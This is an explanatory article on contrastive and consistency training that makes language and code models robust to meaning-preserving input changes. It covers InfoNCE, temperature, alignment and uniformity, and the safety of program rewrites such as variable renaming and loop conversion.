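# Contrastive training to make language models invariant to changes in their input

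## What it means for a language model to be invariant to changes in its input

Large language models often give different answers to two inputs that mean the same thing. Rephrasing an instruction or renaming a variable in a program can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Contrastive training tries to fix this by adding a term to the ordinary training objective. The term pulls together the internal vectors a model computes for an input and for a rewritten copy of it, and pushes apart the vectors of unrelated inputs. Researchers have tried it on small models that classify and search code, and on models that write code or follow instructions.

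The underlying problem is still unsolved. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, fine-tuned four open models with several methods meant to solve it, and the gap between the best and worst wording of a task still came to 40–57% of performance. But whether a model *should* answer both versions of an input the same way depends on how the input was rewritten. A small programming problem illustrates why.

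### One problem, three prompts

The problem comes from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python exercises with hidden test cases, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeFort*, use it to explain their method for making code-writing models more robust. A function receives a number n and has to return the largest smaller number that divides n evenly. For 15 the answer is 5. The model sees a *prompt*, which holds the function's first line and its docstring (the plain-language description underneath), and has to write the *completion*, which is the rest of the function. With the docstring slightly shortened, the prompt and a correct completion look like this:

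```python
def largest_divisor(n: int) -> int:
    """Find the largest number that divides n evenly, smaller than n"""
    # --- completion ---
    for i in reversed(range(n)):
        if n % i == 0:
            return i
```

The loop counts down from n − 1 and returns the first number that leaves no remainder.

Now swap two words of the docstring for synonyms from a dictionary:

```python
def largest_divisor(n: int) -> int:
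    """Find the largest number that separate n evenly, modest than n"""
```

Replacing words with synonyms automatically often makes the English awkward, as it has here, but the task is the same and a patient reader can still understand it. The original completion is still correct without any changes.

For the third version the prompt has to be longer, because the variable i does not appear until the loop begins. So the prompt now includes the first line of the loop, and the model has to supply only the last two lines. Rename i to b in that prompt, and a correct ending becomes:

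```python
    for b in reversed(range(n)):
        # --- completion ---
        if n % b == 0:
            return b
```

Here the old ending fails. It refers to i, no variable of that name exists any more, and Python stops with an error.

Both edits are *transformations*, which are rewrites of the input that keep its meaning. Some papers, including *CodeFort*, call them perturbations. The standard collection for code is the benchmark *ReCode* (2022), which has more than 30 transformations covering docstrings, function and variable names, syntax and formatting. They include rephrasing a comment, breaking a line in two, and inserting dead code, which never runs or has no effect.

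### When the right answer has to change

Zhang and colleagues base a definition on the difference between the synonym and the new variable name. Let x be the prompt, y its original completion, and T a transformation. Let Cor(prompt + completion) mean that the prompt and completion, when joined, form a function that passes all the tests.

A kind of transformation is *context-free* if, for every T of that kind,

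Cor(T(x) + y).

The prompt has changed and the original completion is still right. Swapping synonyms in a docstring meets this condition.

A kind of transformation is *context-sensitive* if, for every T of that kind,

Cor(T(x) + T(y)) and not Cor(T(x) + y).

The completion is correct if the same edit is applied to it and wrong if it is left unchanged. Renaming i to b meets this condition. The word "kind" matters in both definitions because variable renaming covers an unlimited number of edits. In the example, either n or i can be given any valid new name.

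The formal conditions are a little stricter than the way people use the labels. If the prompt already contained the whole loop and only a fallback line such as `return 1` remained to be written, renaming `i` would leave the old completion correct, so the edit would fail the second half of the context-sensitive condition. Similarly, changing `largest_divisor` to `largestDivisor` is harmless here because the body never calls the function, but in a recursive function the completion would have to use the new name. Which label fits an edit therefore depends on the program and where the prompt stops, even though the definitions apply each label to a whole kind of edit.

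With f(x) for the completion that the model itself writes, Zhang and colleagues call a model *robust* to a kind of transformation if, for every T of that kind,

Cor(T(x) + f(T(x))).

Robustness here means that the model still completes the prompt with a working function however the prompt is transformed. The outputs must be correct, but they need not be identical. A model that answers every wording with the same broken function is consistent but not robust. The output can also change without any loss of robustness, as when a model solves the original prompt with a `for` loop and the reworded one with a `while` loop. Training for consistency can therefore help only where the model already gets at least one version right. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) accept this limit for their own method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, which makes existing good behaviour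 more robust but teaches no new good behaviour.

### Tokens, hidden states and two kinds of model

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each layer updates the vector at every position using the vectors at other positions, a step called attention. The vector for a token at a given layer is called a *hidden state*. After reading the loop header of the third prompt, for example, the model has one hidden state per layer for each token in the header, including `b`, `in` and the colon.

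What a hidden state contains depends on which positions the model may look at, and here two designs differ.

An *encoder* reads the whole input at once and turns it into vectors. It is usually trained by masked language modelling, in which some tokens are hidden and the model fills them in using the words on both sides of the gap, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) stresses. Encoders for code are small by present standards. *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses models of roughly 125 million parameters and hides 15% of the tokens during training. It puts a special marker token at the front of each program and takes that marker's hidden state as a summary of the whole program. Clone detection compares these summary vectors to find programs in a pool that do the same thing, and code classification uses them to predict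 which problem a program solves. Neither result should depend on whether the programmer named a variable i or b.

A *generative model* is a decoder-only model that predicts each token from the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens x₁ … xₙ, training minimises

L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives high probability to each token that actually comes next. To write a completion, the model predicts one token, appends it, and repeats. Each position can attend only to its left, so the hidden state of the first token has seen nothing else, and only the last one has had access to the entire input. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) makes the same point to explain why, when a generative model keeps this left-to-right restriction, its last token gives a much better summary of a text than the alternatives tried there.

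A generative model also predicts the next token from that last vector, so the vector has to both summarize the text so far and carry the information needed to predict what comes next. An encoder for clone detection only has to produce the summary.

### Invariance and equivariance

Computer vision has an older vocabulary for this. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, asked what happens to a network's internal description of a picture when someone flips or rotates the picture. In the notation of this subject, let q be anything one computes from an input x. Then q is *equivariant* to a transformation T if there is a map M_T such that

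q(T(x)) = M_T(q(x)).

A function q of the input x is *equivariant* to a change T if applying T to x and then computing q gives the same result as computing q(x) and then applying a fixed, corresponding change M_T. *Invariance* is the special case in which M_T changes nothing, so q(T(x)) = q(x).

Lenc and Vedaldi point out that if the input can be recovered from q, some M_T always exists, because one can undo q, apply T, and compute q again. So they also ask that M_T be simple, for instance linear, and fixed, meaning that the same map works for every input. Without these requirements, almost any representation would count as equivariant.

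Let q be the completion that the model writes, and the two categories of transformation fall into place. After a context-free transformation the old completion remains correct, so invariance is an acceptable goal for the output. After a context-sensitive one the output should be equivariant, and M_T is the edit that replaces i with b in the completion. (Neither is strictly necessary for robustness, since a model may always find another working solution.)

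A model's hidden states can change with its input even when its output is invariant. *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics* (Pei, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. The statements `x=2; y=4` do the same thing in either order, so a tool that looks for bugs should return the same result for both orders. When two statements are swapped in the paper's model, the two corresponding vectors swap places in the sequence but their contents stay the same. A final step such as averaging then ignores the order, so the representation is equivariant and the prediction is invariant. Pei and colleagues build this property into the attention layers and can prove that it holds for reordered statements, which training on examples cannot guarantee.

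Training a network to ignore a harmless transformation can make its representations worse. The best-known evidence comes from images. *Equivariant Contrastive Learning* (Dangovski, Jing and colleagues, 2021) started from a standard contrastive method in which the network learned to ignore how a picture had been cropped. It then added a second transformation and taught the network either to ignore it or to predict which version of it had been applied. For horizontal flips and conversion to greyscale, the features identified the object in a picture more accurately when the network learned to ignore the change. For quarter-turn rotations, vertical flips and colour inversion, they were more accurate when it learned to predict the change. Rotating a picture of a dog doesn't change which animal it shows, but a network that ignores the rotation loses useful information about which way up the picture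 is. *DiffCSE* (2022) applied the idea to sentences, with vectors that stay the same under dropout (the random switching-off of parts of the network) but remain sensitive to replaced words.

### Why a model that writes code must keep the name

For a generative model, the case against full invariance is stronger than those experiments suggest, because it follows from how the model works. Suppose training made the hidden states for the prompt with i and the prompt with b identical at every layer and position. The model's output depends on the prompt only through those vectors. The top-layer vector at the last position determines the next-token probabilities, and later tokens can use the prompt only by attending to the vectors at its positions. Every possible completion would therefore have the same probability after either prompt. The model could no longer favour i after one prompt and b after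 the other, and any completion that used the loop variable by name would crash in one of the two functions.

Milder versions do less damage. The two correct endings start with the same few tokens after the loop header (a line break, `if`, `n` and the percent sign), and the model needs the name only after those. If a training term matched only the top-layer vector at the end of the prompt, the hidden states at the position of `b` could still hold the name, and attention could fetch it from there when the model needed it.

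There is some direct evidence that transformers track variables this way. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a model that learned to trace variables through synthetic programs of 17 lines, in which every line but the last set a variable equal to a constant or another variable. Interventions on the model's internal vectors showed that it used them as a kind of addressable memory, with particular attention components moving information between positions. These programs are much simpler than real code, and a large code model may track variables in a less orderly way. Still, if the hidden states encode a variable's name, a loss that erases differences between hidden states could erase the name too.

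These objections don't apply to matching hidden states when the right answer is the same for both prompts. Irpan and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions to which they had added a hint in favour of a wrong answer. While a small model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the question with the hint, they overwrote its hidden states at every layer and prompt position with those from the question without it. The model then resisted the hint in 86% of cases, up from 49%. However, when they instead trained the model to make its hidden states agree at all positions, its behaviour diverged, so they matched only the states for the text that both prompts share at the end. The divergence was probably because the two prompts have different words at the same position elsewhere, so the training pushed together vectors that should have differed.

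### Three ways to train for robustness

Sadrieh and Štefánik sort the existing training methods into three families. Data augmentation, which they group under "data construction", trains the model in the ordinary way on several versions of each example, without comparing the versions. Output matching adds a term to the loss that penalises differences between the probabilities the model assigns to its output on two versions of an example. Zhang and colleagues use a form of output matching called logit pairing. Representation matching, which includes contrastive training, applies the extra term to the model's hidden states.

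The argument for changing a model's internal representations rests partly on a finding by Aissi and colleagues, cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), that hidden states by default group prompts by wording rather than meaning. Two paraphrases of one instruction can therefore be further apart than two different instructions that share most of their words.

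## How a contrastive loss pulls two versions of an input together

Contrastive training directly adjusts the distances between hidden states. It compares the hidden state of one input, the *anchor*, with that of a transformed copy, the *positive*, and with those of unrelated inputs, the *negatives*. The loss is low when the anchor is more similar to its positive than to its negatives.

The largest-divisor prompt can serve as an anchor, with the synonym version as its positive. The negatives might be one prompt to find the smallest divisor of n above 1 and another to reverse a string. The model processes all four prompts, and one hidden state from each serves as that prompt's summary.

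### InfoNCE term by term

The usual contrastive loss is called InfoNCE. It measures how alike two vectors u and v are by their cosine similarity,

s(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ means that only direction counts.

Let s⁺ be the similarity between the anchor and its positive, and s₁ … s_K its similarities to K negatives. The loss for this anchor is

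L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ) ) ].

The numerator contains only the positive, while the denominator also includes all the negatives, so the fraction lies between 0 and 1. It is the probability of picking the positive out of K + 1 candidates when more similar candidates get more weight. Taking −log of that probability gives the cross-entropy loss used to train ordinary classifiers. The *temperature* τ divides every similarity before the exponential, so a small τ magnifies the differences between them. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still states the loss in this form, with cosine similarity and independently drawn negatives.

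The idea of learning by telling real samples from random ones predates InfoNCE. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) traces it to noise-contrastive estimation (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010). Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced InfoNCE in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). In their speech experiments, the model summarised a recording up to some moment, then had to pick the true later segment out of a set that also contained random ones. They scored each candidate with a learned matrix, whereas later work uses cosine similarity. They also proved that log N − L, where N is the number of candidates and L is the loss, is a lower bound on the mutual information between the summary and the later segment, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Many later papers used this bound to justify the loss. That justification is shaky,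 because experiments cited in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) showed that optimising a tighter bound can produce worse representations.

The most important step for invariance was SimCLR, a method for images. In *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) compared two transformed copies of the same picture, each with its own random crop, colour change and blur, instead of predicting later segments. They also needed no separate store of negatives, because the negatives come from the same batch. A batch of N pictures yields 2N copies, and the negatives for each copy are the 2(N − 1) copies of the other pictures, or 16,382 at the largest batch size. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025)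 calls SimCLR a central reference point for the algorithms that followed.

Researchers then applied the method to text. According to *DiffCSE*, DeCLUTR used overlapping passages as positives and distant ones as negatives. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, more simply ran the same sentence through a pre-trained encoder twice, with fresh random dropout each time, so that the two vectors differed slightly. This scored 82.5 on a standard test of sentence similarity, compared with 77.4 when they replaced a word with a synonym and 75.9 when they deleted a word. The scores measure how well the vectors match human judgements of similarity, not how robust they are to synonyms.

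### One anchor at two temperatures

In an invented example, the divisor prompt has similarity 0.9 to its synonym version, 0.7 to the smallest-divisor prompt and 0.2 to the string prompt. At temperature 0.5, the three exponentials are about 6.05, 4.06 and 1.49. The positive's share of the total is 52%, so the loss is −log 0.52, or about 0.65. With the same vectors at temperature 0.05, the exponentials are about 66 million, 1.2 million and 55. The positive's share rises to 98%, and the loss falls to about 0.018.

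To see what training does next, write the loss as

L = −s⁺/τ + log( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ),

and let P⁺ and Pⱼ be the shares of the positive and of negative j in the sum inside the logarithm. Differentiating with respect to each similarity gives

∂L/∂s⁺ = −(1 − P⁺)/τ,

∂L/∂sⱼ = Pⱼ/τ.

Training moves against the gradient. The loss has a negative derivative with respect to the positive's similarity, so a training step raises that similarity. Its derivative with respect to each negative's similarity is positive, so the step lowers all of those similarities, each in proportion to its share. Because the shares add up to 1, the pull on the positive is as strong as all the pushes on the negatives combined, as Wang and Liu (2020) point out in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*.

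| | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.018 | 0.65 |
| Share of the positive, P⁺ | 0.982 | 0.522 |
| Pull on the positive | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Push on the negative at 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Push on the negative at 0.2 | 0.00002 | 0.26 |
| Part of the push that goes to the nearer negative | over 99.99% | 73% |

At the low temperature, the string prompt has practically no influence. The smallest-divisor prompt receives almost all of the push because it is most easily confused with the anchor.

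The same calculation works for the vectors themselves. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives the gradient for the anchor's vector u, here taken to have length 1, as

∂L/∂u = −(W/τ) ( v⁺ − Σⱼ rⱼ vⱼ ),

where v⁺ and vⱼ are the vectors of the positive and the negatives, W = 1 − P⁺ is the total share of the negatives, and rⱼ is the part of the push that goes to negative j. A training step moves the anchor towards its positive and away from a weighted average of its negatives, in which the closest ones count most. W scales the whole step. As the positive's share approaches 1, W approaches 0 and learning from this anchor fades out.

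In the table, the pull is weaker at the lower temperature because the loss there is already close to zero. But when two paraphrases lie further apart than two different instructions, the pull is much stronger at the lower temperature. If the synonym version had similarity 0.7 and the smallest-divisor prompt 0.9, the pull would be about 19.6 at temperature 0.05 and only 1.3 at temperature 0.5.

A loss close to zero shows that the positive is clearly the nearest candidate to the anchor, but the two versions can still be far apart. The loss depends only on the gaps between similarities, because adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the fraction unchanged. An anchor with similarity 0.3 to its positive and 0.1 and −0.4 to its negatives has the same loss as the example, 0.018 at temperature 0.05, and the same weak pull, even though a similarity of 0.3 means an angle of about 73 degrees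 between the two versions.

### Choosing the temperature

Wang and Liu work out both extremes. As τ goes to 0, the loss approaches

(1/τ) · max(s_max − s⁺, 0),

where s_max is the similarity to the closest negative. Only that one negative counts, and the loss vanishes as soon as the positive is nearer. When they trained image networks with this limit as the objective, the networks learned nothing useful. As τ grows without bound, the push becomes equal for all negatives, however dissimilar they already are. This also worked badly. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a linear classifier on the resulting features reached 39.3%, against 56.4% with InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.3. When they kept the equal push but restricted it to the anchor's 4,095 nearest negatives, accuracy rose to 55.7%. So most of the benefit of a moderate temperature seems to come from concentrating the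 push on negatives that are hard to tell from the anchor.

By concentrating the loss on the nearest negatives, a low temperature also pushes apart inputs that belong together. The nearest negatives often resemble the anchor in ways that matter, and the loss has no information about which ones do. In a batch of programs, one of them might be another correct solution to the same problem, which makes it a *false negative*. Wang and Liu measured the effect as the average similarity between pictures of the same class. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.04 after training at a temperature of 0.07 and 0.37 after training at 1.0.

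They also found that positives end up closer together at higher temperatures. Their explanation is that at low temperatures, the hardest negatives share so much content with the anchor's own copies that pushing those negatives away interferes with pulling the copies in. This is a reason to avoid very low temperatures if two versions of a prompt should have nearly the same vector, even though such temperatures make the loss itself small.

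Nobody has found a temperature that is best everywhere. Wang and Liu's image networks did best at 0.2 or 0.3, while *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), which uses class labels to choose positives, reports that 0.1 worked best for its main image network. For sentence encoders that Wang and Isola trained on books, the best temperature was 0.075 or 0.05, depending on the test. These comparisons differ in data, batch size and network, so a temperature that worked in one is at most a starting point for code or instructions.

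The loss is not a guide to choosing the temperature either. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, networks trained at a temperature of 0.05 picked the right positive out of the batch 90.5% of the time, compared with 68.2% for those trained at 0.5. Yet a classifier using their features reached 59.7% and 60.7% accuracy, respectively, compared with 64.4% at a temperature of 0.1. Networks trained without normalising the vectors' lengths picked the right positive about 92% of the time, but produced the worst features in the comparison.

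### Why pulling alone fails

A loss that only rewards a high s⁺ trains a network to give two versions of an input the same vector, but the network can do this by giving every input the same vector. The vectors then contain no information about the inputs, a failure known as *collapse*.

When the loss includes negatives, collapse no longer minimizes it. If all vectors are identical, all similarities are equal, so the positive's share is 1/(K + 1) and the loss is log(K + 1) at any temperature. That is about 1.10 with two negatives, well above the 0.65 in the example, and about 9.7 with SimCLR's 16,382 negatives. At exact collapse, the pull and the push on the anchor's vector cancel, so the gradient is zero, but the state is unstable because any small separation between unrelated inputs lowers the loss.

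Wang and Isola deliberately caused collapse in image networks. They trained the networks with one loss term that pulls positives together and another that spreads all vectors out, and varied the weights of the two terms. When the pulling term's weight was much larger, every image got the same vector. The features stayed good, and the exact ratio made little difference, as long as the pulling term's weight was less than about four times the other's.

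A loss that only pushes vectors apart also fails. In one variant, Gao and colleagues gave both copies of a sentence the same dropout pattern, so the two vectors were identical throughout training and there was no distance between them to reduce. The score on the similarity test dropped from 82.5 to 43.6. The encoder still learned to spread sentences out, but sentences with nearly the same meaning drifted apart. A contrastive loss teaches an encoder to tolerate differences only if the two members of a pair differ.

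Several image methods prevent collapse without negatives, as von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) describe in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. BYOL and SimSiam, for example, block the gradient through one of the two copies, while Barlow Twins penalises correlation between the numbers in a vector.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola turned the pull and the push into two quantities that one can measure on any encoder f whose vectors have length 1. *Alignment* is the average squared distance between the two members of a positive pair,

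E ‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖²,

where E stands for the average. For vectors of length 1 the squared distance equals 2 − 2s, so a similarity of 0.9 corresponds to 0.2. *Uniformity* is

log E exp(−2 ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²),

where x and y are two inputs drawn independently. It is lowest when the vectors are spread evenly over the sphere of all possible directions. For both measures, lower is better.

Their main theorem connects these ideas to InfoNCE. For a fixed temperature, as the number of negatives K grows without limit, L − log K approaches

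−(1/τ) E[ f(x)·f(x⁺) ] + E_x[ log E_y exp( f(x)·f(y)/τ ) ].

The first term is smallest exactly when both members of every pair have the same vector. The second is smallest exactly when the vectors are perfectly uniform, provided some encoder can achieve this. As the number of negatives K grows, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

The theorem assumes that negatives are independent draws from the data. It also assumes that the pairs are symmetric, meaning that either member is equally likely to be the anchor, and that each member taken alone looks like an ordinary draw from the same data. Training that always uses original programs as anchors and transformed copies as positives breaks this condition. Using each version as the anchor in turn, with both kinds among the negatives, as SimCLR does, restores it. If the data consist of finitely many inputs and their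 transformed copies, no training can achieve both perfect alignment and even coverage of the sphere, because perfect alignment puts all copies of one input at a single point, and finitely many points can't cover a sphere evenly. A real encoder has to compromise between the two.

Both properties seem to matter in practice. Wang and Isola took an image encoder trained at a poor temperature and trained it further. Optimising only alignment or only uniformity made its features worse, and optimising both made them better. The two measures describe much of what InfoNCE does, but training with them alone gave mixed results compared with InfoNCE. On images, it did slightly better, for example 81.2% against 80.5% on one benchmark. On text, it did worse. When they used the sentence vectors to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the two terms reached 73.8% and the contrastive loss 77.5%.

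Alignment and uniformity are also useful for diagnosing a pre-trained language model. Gao and colleagues found that sentence vectors from the encoder BERT have good alignment but poor uniformity before any contrastive training. The vectors crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated sentences have similar vectors. This is consistent with the finding that hidden states group prompts by wording, since a paraphrase can be close to the original while something unrelated is even closer. A high cosine similarity between two versions of a prompt is therefore weak evidence of invariance unless we know how similar unrelated prompts are. SimCSE's gain came mostly from spreading the vectors out while keeping paraphrases about as close as before.

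### What the vectors keep and what they lose

Von Kügelgen and colleagues show, for an idealised case, which information remains in the vectors if training succeeds on both counts. They assume that a hidden description with two parts generates every input. The *content* c is the part that the transformations never change, and the *style* s is the part that they may change. Style can depend on content, but not the other way round.

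In this setting, consider an encoder g that minimises

E ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x′ is the transformed copy and H is entropy, which is large when the outputs spread out evenly. They prove that g(x) then contains all the information about the content and nothing else. The link to InfoNCE is that, with very many negatives, its push acts roughly as an estimate of this entropy. The reasoning is fairly intuitive. Any trace of style would make the two copies differ and so cost alignment, while dropping part of the content would waste a chance to spread the outputs out.

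The conditions are strict:

- A smooth, invertible function produces the input from content and style, both of which vary continuously, and nearly every combination of values can occur.
- The transformation leaves the content exactly unchanged, and every style variable has some chance of changing.
- The encoder is smooth, has exactly as many outputs as there are content variables, and reaches the true minimum of the objective.

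Programs and sentences are discrete, so the proof does not cover them, though von Kügelgen and colleagues believe the results hold more broadly. For code, the theorem is best read as describing what a contrastive loss tends towards.

Their experiments on synthetic data fit the theory. With five content and five style variables, the learned vectors predicted the content almost perfectly in every setting (R² of 0.98 or more, where 1 is perfect). They barely predicted the style when it was independent of the content (0.07), but predicted it fairly well when it depended on the content (0.80). The 0.80 is consistent with the theorem, because much of the style can then be predicted from the content alone. Something similar should happen with code. Programmers often call a loop counter i, so a test that recovers the name i from a vector may only be detecting that the program has a loop counter.

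The result was messier on rendered images of objects. No transformation changed an object's class, so the class was content and the vectors should have kept it. When the training used colour changes alone, a classifier could identify the class from the vectors in only 42% of cases. The figure was 28% with large crops alone and 97% with both. Chen and colleagues had met the same problem in SimCLR and suspected that the network was taking a shortcut. Two crops of one picture usually share their colours, so a network can match them by colour and learn little else. A code encoder could take a similar shortcut if every transformed copy kept its comments or unusual constants, because those would be enough to identify the positive.

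The choice of transformations determines what counts as content and what counts as style. If the training pairs include renamed variables, names become style, and the loss rewards an encoder for discarding them. This suits clone detection but can harm a code generator, which must keep using the new name. Equivariance was meant to avoid this problem.

### What a low loss leaves open

InfoNCE compares one vector per input and does not include the hidden states at other layers or token positions. The resulting invariance can be largely limited to that vector, as SimCLR shows. SimCLR applies the loss after a small extra network called a projection head, which is discarded after training. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues added rotations to the training transformations, then tried to predict from the vectors which of four rotations had been applied to a picture. They succeeded 25.6% of the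 time using the head's output, about the rate of guessing, and 67.6% of the time using the layer just before it. The head had learned to remove information that the rest of the network still carried. This may be useful in a code generator, since a variable's name could survive at positions not included in the loss, but the model could also keep reacting to a transformation through those positions.

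A low loss on one set of transformations doesn't show that a model is invariant to others. In the experiments with rendered objects, networks trained on colour changes retained almost no information about the background colour (R² of 0.01), while networks trained on crops retained all of it (R² of 1.00). Similarly, a model that has learned to ignore renamed variables may still react to inserted dead code, because it was never trained on pairs of programs that differed in that way.

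The loss also doesn't constrain the output probabilities directly. At a similarity of 0.9, two vectors of length 1 are still 0.45 apart. If that difference lies along the direction that separates two candidate tokens, the model can rank those tokens differently for the two prompts. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so two vectors can have a similarity of 1 and still give different probabilities if the model doesn't normalise them before its output layer. Logit pairing avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities themselves. How much the problem matters in practice has to be tested. In one early test, Zhang and colleagues trained code generators with a contrastive loss on whole-sequence vectors that had worked for encoders, and robustness barely improved.

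## Making transformed copies and deciding which pairs count as equal

In contrastive training, all information about meaning comes from the training pairs. If a positive pair contains programs that behave differently, the encoder learns to ignore the difference. It also learns to tell equivalent programs apart if one is used as a negative for the other. Good pairs therefore require rewrites that preserve behaviour and a record of which copies are equivalent.

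The methods below all start with a real program and rewrite it automatically, because equivalent programs are difficult to collect. *Contrastive Code Representation Learning* (2020), which introduced a method called ContraCode, explains that no procedure can decide for every two programs whether they are equivalent, and that approximate checks are slow and require running untrusted code. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) add in *ContraBERT* that a given function may not have an equivalent anywhere in the dataset.

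### Sources of rewrites

*ReCode* is a benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues used its transformations to produce training pairs. The transformations fall into four classes.

| Class | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | The plain-language description | Synonyms, another tense, translation into German and back, typos, random capitals |
| Function name | The name of the function | `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong` or `discover_char_long` |
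| Syntax | Code that the prompt already contains | Dead code, `a<b` turned into `b>a`, a for-loop turned into a while-loop, a new variable name |
| Format | The layout | Blank lines, tabs for spaces, one line split into two, a docstring turned into comments |

*ReCode* rewrites docstrings with a library made for ordinary English, which can damage words that refer to code. For example, a rewrite might move the brackets in "Create a list a[][]". *ReCode* therefore parses the program first and exempts the names of functions, variables and types. Syntax and format rewrites need some code, so for those two classes the prompt also includes the first half of the reference solution. *ReCode* renames the variable that occurs most often to `VAR_0`, a random string of letters and digits, or a name that CodeBERT, a widely used code encoder, predicts from the surrounding code.

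Five people checked 150 pairs of original and rewritten prompts. For 90% of the pairs, a majority judged that the rewrite preserved the meaning exactly. That is good enough for a benchmark, but perhaps one in ten training pairs would not have exactly the same meaning. One of the benchmark's examples of synonym substitution replaces "string" with "chain", which a programmer might not recognise.

ContraCode transforms programs with compilers that output the same language they take in. Such compilers are usually used to shorten code or make it harder to read. ContraCode gets 11 transformations from two of these tools for JavaScript, Babel and Terser, including inserting and removing dead code. Compiler writers take great care to preserve behaviour, so the copies should behave like the originals. However, *CONCORD* (Ding, Pujar and colleagues, 2023) objects that the output contains names and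 structures that people rarely write.

The third source is rules that edit a program's syntax tree, which represents the code as nested statements and expressions instead of a string of characters. An early example is Corder, from *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Code Retrieval and Summarization via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020). The tree shows which occurrences of i are the variable, so a rule can rename i to b in the largest-divisor function without also turning `if` into `bf`, as replacing every letter i in the text would.

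### Six rewrites and when they are safe

He et al. state their rules more carefully than most. Their method, invariant pretraining (InvPT), uses six rewrites. In the table, p stands for a condition and B for a block of code.

| Rewrite | Before | After | Safe if | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | `i` | `qzr` | Every occurrence changes and no two variables get the same name | Java, C/C++, Python |
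| While to for | `while (p) {B}` | `for (; p; ) {B}` | Always | Java, C/C++ |
| For to while | `for (init; p; inc) {B}` | `init; while (p) {B; inc}` | B contains no `continue` | Java, C/C++ |
| Expand `++` | `x++` | `x += 1` | x is an ordinary number and nothing uses the value of `x++` | Java, C/C++ |
| Expand `+=` | `x += 1` | `x = x + 1` | x is an ordinary number | Java, C/C++, Python |
| Reverse an if | `if (p) {B1} else {B2}` | `if (!p) {B2} else {B1}` | Always | Java, C/C++, Python |

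The condition on for-loops is easy to miss. This C code adds up the numbers from 0 to 4 but skips 2, and if `sum` starts at 0, the result is 8:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < 5; i++) {
    if (i == 2) continue;
    sum += i;
}
```

The rewrite moves the increment to the end of the body:

```c
int i = 0;
while (i < 5) {
    if (i == 2) continue;
    sum += i;
    i++;
}
```

In a for-loop, `continue` still runs `i++` before the next round, but in the while-loop it skips `i++`, so `i` stays at 2 and the program never stops. InvPT's tools therefore don't convert any for-loop that contains `continue`. When a loop declares its own counter, they also put braces around the converted code so that the counter isn't visible in the rest of the function.

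He and colleagues leave Python loops out, because a Python for-loop steps through a sequence instead of testing a condition. *ReCode* does convert them. In one of its examples, a function that deletes a character from a string `s` changes from `for i in range(len(s))` to `while i < len(s)`. Python computes the length once for the for-loop, but before each pass of the while-loop. The two versions agree only because the function leaves the loop as soon as it has shortened `s`.

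Replacing `x++` with `x += 1` is safe only when the code doesn't use the expression's value. If x is 3, then `y = x++` sets y to 3, while `y = (x += 1)` sets it to 4. CONCORD correctly rewrites `y = x++` as `y = x; x = x + 1`.

Expanding `+=` is where InvPT's own rules fall short. In Python, the effect of `+=` depends on what x is. For a list, it changes the existing list, whereas `x = x + e` builds a new one:

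```python
a = [1, 2]
b = a          # a second name for the same list
a += [3]       # b is now [1, 2, 3]

a = [1, 2]
b = a
a = a + [3]    # b is still [1, 2]
```

A Python syntax tree doesn't record types, so InvPT rewrites every `+=`, whatever the variable's type. He and colleagues expect few errors because simple arithmetic dominates their competition programs. But those programs are the test data, and the training pairs come from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions from open-source projects, where lists and arrays are probably more common. They acknowledge that they did not measure how many pairs are affected. Java has a smaller problem, which affects some numeric types. If `x` is a `byte`, `x += 1` compiles but `x = x + 1` does not. Since an encoder never runs the code, a few such pairs are unlikely to do much harm.

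### Rewrites that change what the program does

Four of ContraBERT's code rewrites should preserve behaviour: renaming functions, renaming variables, inserting dead code and reordering independent statements. A fifth deletes a random line from the function, which does not preserve behaviour.

In the largest-divisor function, deleting the line `if n % i == 0:` leaves a loop that returns its first value, so the answer for 15 becomes 14 instead of 5. Deleting either of the other two lines leaves code that Python cannot run. The loss still treats the damaged copy as a positive and pulls its representation towards the original's. In the theory of content and style, any single line then counts as style, and the encoder lowers the loss by discarding it.

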